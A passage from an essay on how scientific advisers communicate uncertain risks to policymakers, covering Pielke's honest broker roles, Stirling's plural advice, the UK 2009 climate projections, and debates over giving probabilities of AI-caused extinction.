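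Stephen John disputes Betz's main example, arguing in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* that the climate panel still has to translate scientific claims for its readers. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise holds that advisers cannot avoid value judgements in practice, partly because of the form their advice has to take. In the UK's risk register, for example, the lowest band of likelihood ends at 0.2%. A scientist who thinks a risk is somewhere between 0.1% and 0.4% has to choose a band, and so must decide whether it would be worse to put the risk too low or too high.

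An adviser's audience matters too. A scientist working for one ministry can ask how it weighs the two mistakes and choose the band accordingly, but one who publishes a figure for everyone can't do this because her readers weigh them differently. John argues in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* that scientists should keep such value judgments out of public statements. The virologist could then reasonably be more cautious in a private briefing than in a newspaper, provided he told the minister what he was doing.

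### Showing officials the disagreement

Betz wants scientists to qualify their answer, while Andy Stirling, who has served on several British advisory committees, thinks they should often give more than one. In *Keep it complex*, Stirling (2010) accepts a single risk estimate for airline safety or familiar diseases, where there are plenty of records. For other risks he wants advice to be "plural and conditional", meaning that advisers should set out several reasonable interpretations of the evidence and say which assumptions and values each depends on.

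One researcher compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different ways of producing energy. Many gave a very narrow range of uncertainty or none, but the studies' results differed by many orders of magnitude. An official could use them to support ranking the technologies in almost any order.

In a 1999 study of genetically modified crops funded by the food company Unilever, Stirling and his colleagues asked leading science advisers to score different ways of growing food on several criteria and to weight each criterion by importance. For example, an adviser might give organic farming 8 out of 10 for the environment and 3 for yield, and give modified crops 4 and 9. If the environment gets 70% of the weight, organic farming wins by 6.5 to 5.5. If it gets 30%, modified crops win by 7.5 to 4.5. A minister who sees both results learns that she has to decide how much yield matters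 relative to the environment, which she would not learn from a committee's agreed recommendation.

Several civil servants told Stirling that such results would be "absolutely no use" for making policy. But when he presented them to the responsible cabinet minister, Mo Mowlam, she welcomed them, and he concluded that the obstacle was the people around her. One minister's reaction is weak evidence about ministers in general, and Stirling was presenting his own work. Still, the story is a reason not to assume that officials want a single number just because their staff say so.

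He also cites the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates and publishes its members' differing views with their reasons. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the committee settles its disagreements by majority vote. A minister who receives four conflicting interpretations of a pandemic risk has to settle the matter alone, with less expertise than any of the people who disagree.

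Some specialists share Stirling's view that forcing experts to agree can be counterproductive, but prefer a different remedy. Resources' *The Cooke Method* (2010) describes one of them, Willy Aspinall, who advises on volcanic eruptions and earthquakes. He would use a structured elicitation to measure how uncertain the experts are and build the result into the decision. This works if the experts are answering the same question, but not if one is estimating whether the crops are safe and another whether they are safer than what farmers grow now. Stirling calls this kind of disagreement ambiguity.

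Jasanoff (2003) goes further in *Technologies of Humility*, rejecting the idea that experts first establish the truth and then present it to people in power. She argues that, after disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and mad cow disease, governments need regular ways of dealing with what nobody can predict. She calls these technologies of humility and suggests that they focus on framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. For the virologist's laboratory, this might mean asking what the experiments are for, who would suffer most in a pandemic, whether the same people would benefit from the research, and how anyone would discover that the safety rules were failing. She wants citizens to help answer such questions because the questions are not purely technical.

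A minister could act on some of the answers to Jasanoff's questions without a probability. But the list gives the minister no way to decide how much to spend on this laboratory rather than on another danger. The adviser who writes the questions also has a good deal of influence over what is discussed.

### When does contesting the question become advocacy?

The main objection to contesting a question is that advisers are unelected. When the US Congress asked for estimates of how likely global catastrophes were, it had a right to an answer, or at least to an explanation of why there was none. An expert who decides that Congress should have asked about economic inequality instead may be right, but he is using a position he holds for his technical knowledge to promote a political opinion. Cremer and Kemp make a similar complaint about researchers who build their own idea of a good future into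 the definition of existential risk, so the objection also applies to people who supply numbers.

The political scientist Roger Pielke drew the necessary distinctions in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He described four roles that a scientist can choose. The virologist could fill any of them:

| Role | What the virologist does |
|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publishes research on laboratory accidents without considering how the minister might use it |
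| Science arbiter | Answers her factual question: 0.01% to 0.1% a year |
| Issue advocate | Recommends that she ban the experiments |
| Honest broker | Describes what could happen if she bans them, tightens containment or leaves them alone |

Pielke accepts open advocacy as a normal part of democracy but objects to what he calls stealth issue advocacy, in which a scientist claims to be reporting only the science while promoting a particular policy. A virologist who tells a minister that "the science shows these experiments must stop" is doing this, because no accident record can show that the risk outweighs the benefits.

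An advocate tries to reduce the minister's options, whereas a broker tries to expand or clarify them. This gives a fairly good test for an adviser who wants to change the question. He has acted as a broker if the minister can still choose any policy she was considering before, including the ones he dislikes. If his new question has only one sensible answer, he is an advocate and ought to say so.

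An adviser can also mislead by answering the question exactly as the minister put it. Suppose the laboratory's director has persuaded her that the only issue is how likely an accident is, so she asks the virologist only about that. If he gives her a range and says nothing more, he helps the director keep the value of the research out of the discussion, even though everything he said is true.

Pielke thought an adviser's role should depend on how far people agree about values and how uncertain the facts are. If a tornado is approaching, everyone in the building wants to survive and only needs to know whether it is coming their way. By contrast, more facts will not settle a disagreement about abortion. An asteroid heading for Earth would be much like the tornado, so astronomers could act as arbiters. Research on dangerous viruses is closer to the abortion case because people disagree about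 the benefits as well as the danger, so the minister needs a broker.

No single person can be a perfectly neutral broker, because somebody has to decide which options belong on the list. Pielke recognised this and thought committees with varied members would often do the job better. Such a committee can still leave out an option that none of its members takes seriously.

### The UK climate projections of 2009

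In June 2009 the British government published detailed projections of the country's climate for people planning things like drains, railways and hospitals. A 2002 set had given a single result for each emissions scenario. The Met Office, the national weather service, produced the new set, which gave probabilities for squares of land 25 kilometres across. In parts of southern England, for example, the central estimate of summer warming by the 2080s under medium emissions was 4.2 degrees, with a 10% chance of less than 2.2 degrees and a 10% chance of more than 6.8. A program released with the projections simulated possible weather hour by hour for squares 5 kilometres across.

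The Met Office ran its climate model hundreds of times with different settings and gave more weight to the versions that better matched past observations. It then compared the results with those of 12 models from other research centres to estimate how far its model might differ from the real climate.

The philosopher Roman Frigg, the statistician Leonard Smith and the physicist David Stainforth argued in several papers from 2013 onwards that the models could not support such detailed probabilities. They accepted that greenhouse gases were warming the world. One objection was that climate models share weaknesses because their builders use similar ideas and computers. If all 13 models leave out the same process, comparing them will not reveal the error.

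They also argued that a small mistake in a model can grow until its forecasts, including its probabilities, are badly wrong. They used a pond of fish as an illustration, of which the following is a simplified version. Let x be this year's fish population as a share of the largest the pond could hold, and suppose that next year's share is really 4x(1 − x). A biologist's model is almost perfect, but it has 3.96 in place of 4. Both start at 30%:

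| Year | Real population | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 83% |
| 5 | 9% | 31% |
| 8 | 45% | 99% |

The biologist could check the model after one year and find it accurate to within a percentage point, yet its predictions could still be completely wrong by year 8. Running the model from many slightly different starting points would not help, because every run would contain the same mistake.

The philosophers Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied that Frigg and his colleagues had not shown that the climate behaves like the fish in the pond example. The projections were 30-year averages, which may be much less sensitive to small errors than the state of a pond in a particular year. This reply weakens the pond argument but does not address the objection that the models may share a serious mistake.

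The Met Office had a more practical defence. It had told users that the probabilities measured how strongly the available evidence supported each outcome, that they depended on the method, and that the extreme ends were less reliable than the middle. Planners also had to build something, and a single figure for each scenario, as in 2002, would have implied much more certainty than the new ranges did. Rougier and Crucifix give some support to the general method. They argue that the way to explore the total uncertainty is to run one model many times with different settings, even if that means using a less detailed model. They calculate that a suitable set of runs with a typical detailed model would take a single research centre about 100 years.

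But the method is easier to defend than the level of detail. An engineer who receives a probability for one square on the map will naturally think that scientists know something specific about that square, and a general warning in the guidance may not correct this impression. If the real chance of more than 6.8 degrees were 30% instead of 10%, a hospital's cooling system built to cope with 6.8 degrees would be three times as likely to prove inadequate as the hospital believed.

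In November 2018 the Met Office published new projections, which updated the probabilities using newer models and more observations and still gave them for 25-kilometre squares. It also supplied sets of individual simulations, some of them more detailed, without probabilities. A planner can use these to see how a drought might spread across several regions at once, which separate probabilities for each square cannot show. The new projections did not include the earlier weather program. The new probabilities were broadly similar to the old ones, but this is only weak evidence that either set is right, because the same organisation produced both with related methods. Nobody can check the figures for the 2080s until that decade.

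### Two responses to the demand for a probability of AI extinction

People who worry that AI will cause human extinction also disagree about whether to supply numbers. Katja Grace, who studies AI risk and has surveyed AI researchers about it, is struck by how little governments respond when leading scientists put the probability at 10% or more. She thinks it is a mistake to dismiss these figures because they are subjective, as some people do, but suggests that researchers might look for ways to turn their judgements into numbers that institutions already know how to use instead of arguing about it.

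Her example is the stock market. Investors can't watch a company go through the same situation hundreds of times and count how often it goes bankrupt, so they study the company, make guesses, and buy or sell its shares. If the shares will be worth £100 if the company survives and nothing if it fails, a price of £90 implies roughly a 10% chance of failure. Banks and pension funds take that price seriously even though it is based entirely on opinions.

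One reader of Grace's proposal objected that investors lose money when they are wrong, while most AI researchers who estimate the probability of extinction lose nothing. Nobody could collect on a bet about extinction, but insurers might be able to price smaller disasters, such as an AI system shutting down a power grid. Officials would then have a number from people with money at stake, but they would still need somebody's judgement to estimate the risk of extinction from the risk of power cuts.

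Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for more than twenty years, wants people to stop exchanging values of "p(doom)", slang for a person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a post on a discussion forum, collects his reasons. He says a useful probability would depend on what people do, that people who give the same number may have very different theories, and that most of them have no training in estimating probabilities. He finds that forcing his own intuitions into a number may distort them. He also compares the numbers to astrological signs, because people use them to show which group they belong to.

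Two researchers who both put the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI at 20% can disagree about how likely it is to be built and how dangerous it would be. Suppose one is certain that somebody will build it and thinks there is a 20% chance that it would cause extinction. The other thinks there is only a 25% chance that anyone will build it, but an 80% chance of extinction if they do. An official deciding whether to let a company go ahead needs to know whether the risk from building it is 20% or 80%, and she cannot tell from the overall figure.

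Yudkowsky would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. A person who thinks the danger is negligible can answer "nothing". The question brings out practical disagreements, but several readers of the post found it no clearer than the one it replaces. They asked whose policy he meant, and whether "prevent" meant reducing the probability of extinction to 10%, to 1% or to zero. One imagined someone in 1920 asking for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France for 50 years. No policy could have guaranteed that, so anyone giving a sensible answer would have had to say how much safer each policy would make France.

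Yudkowsky also takes the aim of preventing extinction as given and asks only how to achieve it. An official who must weigh that aim against the benefits of AI will want to know how likely extinction is without the policy. Another reader, who works with probabilities that depend on which safety measures people adopt, thought it would be "crazy" to discuss the danger without ever giving an overall estimate.

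Grace and Yudkowsky see different obstacles. Grace hopes a more respectable number will persuade officials, and it may if they ignore the danger because they distrust the number's source. But if officials already take the danger seriously and cannot tell which policy would reduce it, a better overall probability will not help much, and Yudkowsky's objections matter more.

### Giving a range and disputing the question

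An adviser can answer the question and contest it in the same reply. The post about Yudkowsky suggests giving a range instead of a single figure, and separating the overall probability of catastrophe from the probability if somebody soon builds superintelligence with present methods. One reader warned that people would quote the conditional probability as if it were the overall one, although nobody may ever build superintelligence with present methods. The adviser therefore has to state the condition each time they give the conditional probability.

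The virologist might tell the minister: "I estimate the risk at 0.01% to 0.1% a year, based on the accident records I trust most. A respected colleague puts it millions of times lower because he expects quarantine to work almost perfectly. You can't tell from either figure whether the research is worth doing, but I can set out three ways of regulating it." The minister gets the number she asked for, learns why experts disagree, and can see that she still has a choice to make.

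The 2009 climate projections did something similar for sea level. The scientists gave a range for each emissions scenario and added an extreme case, a rise of 0.93 to 1.9 metres around the UK by 2100. They thought it very unlikely and gave it no numerical probability. Engineers could use it to check what would happen to their defences if the main ranges were wrong. Smith has proposed a more general addition, in which scientists publish the probability of a "big surprise" that would make their model's other probabilities irrelevant. That probability resembles the correction that Ord and colleagues apply to safety reports, and is just as hard to estimate.

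If the virologist gives the mixed reply, the minister's staff may copy the range into a summary and leave out the rest, as happened to Stern's figure for extinction. He can make this less likely by putting the condition and the range in the same sentence, and by finding out beforehand what the minister wants the number for. But he does not control the summary, and if he thinks she will use only the number, he may reasonably decide not to give one. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, declined to give a number when an interviewer asked for his probability of doom. He said that he was not confident in his answer and that asking for off-the-cuff numbers implies that they matter more than they do.

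A well-known researcher risks very little by refusing to give a number in an interview, but a government adviser can risk much more, because officials choose whom to consult. Rougier and Crucifix fear that officials will pass over experts who give honestly wide ranges. If they do, an expert who gives no range is presumably even easier to replace. The replacement may be less careful, or officials may make up a figure themselves, as Schneider warned in the dispute over climate scenarios.

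An adviser who disagrees openly can also face retaliation. Stirling sat on the panel that reviewed the science of genetically modified crops for the British government in 2003. Its report described gaps in knowledge and differences of opinion, and neither approved nor rejected the technology. He thought this helped supporters and critics work together, since neither side had to defeat the other. But the panel's minutes also record covert attempts to damage Stirling's career. When he wrote about the panel in 2010, the government had not repeated this approach.

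These are individual stories, mostly from people who favour one kind of advice, so they do not show how often advisers lose influence by refusing to give a number. CERN gave the public no probability of disaster and still switched on its collider. It could do this because it was defending its own project and did not have to persuade anyone else to act. A researcher who wants a reluctant government to spend money on preventing a catastrophe is in a much weaker position and has more reason to offer at least a range.
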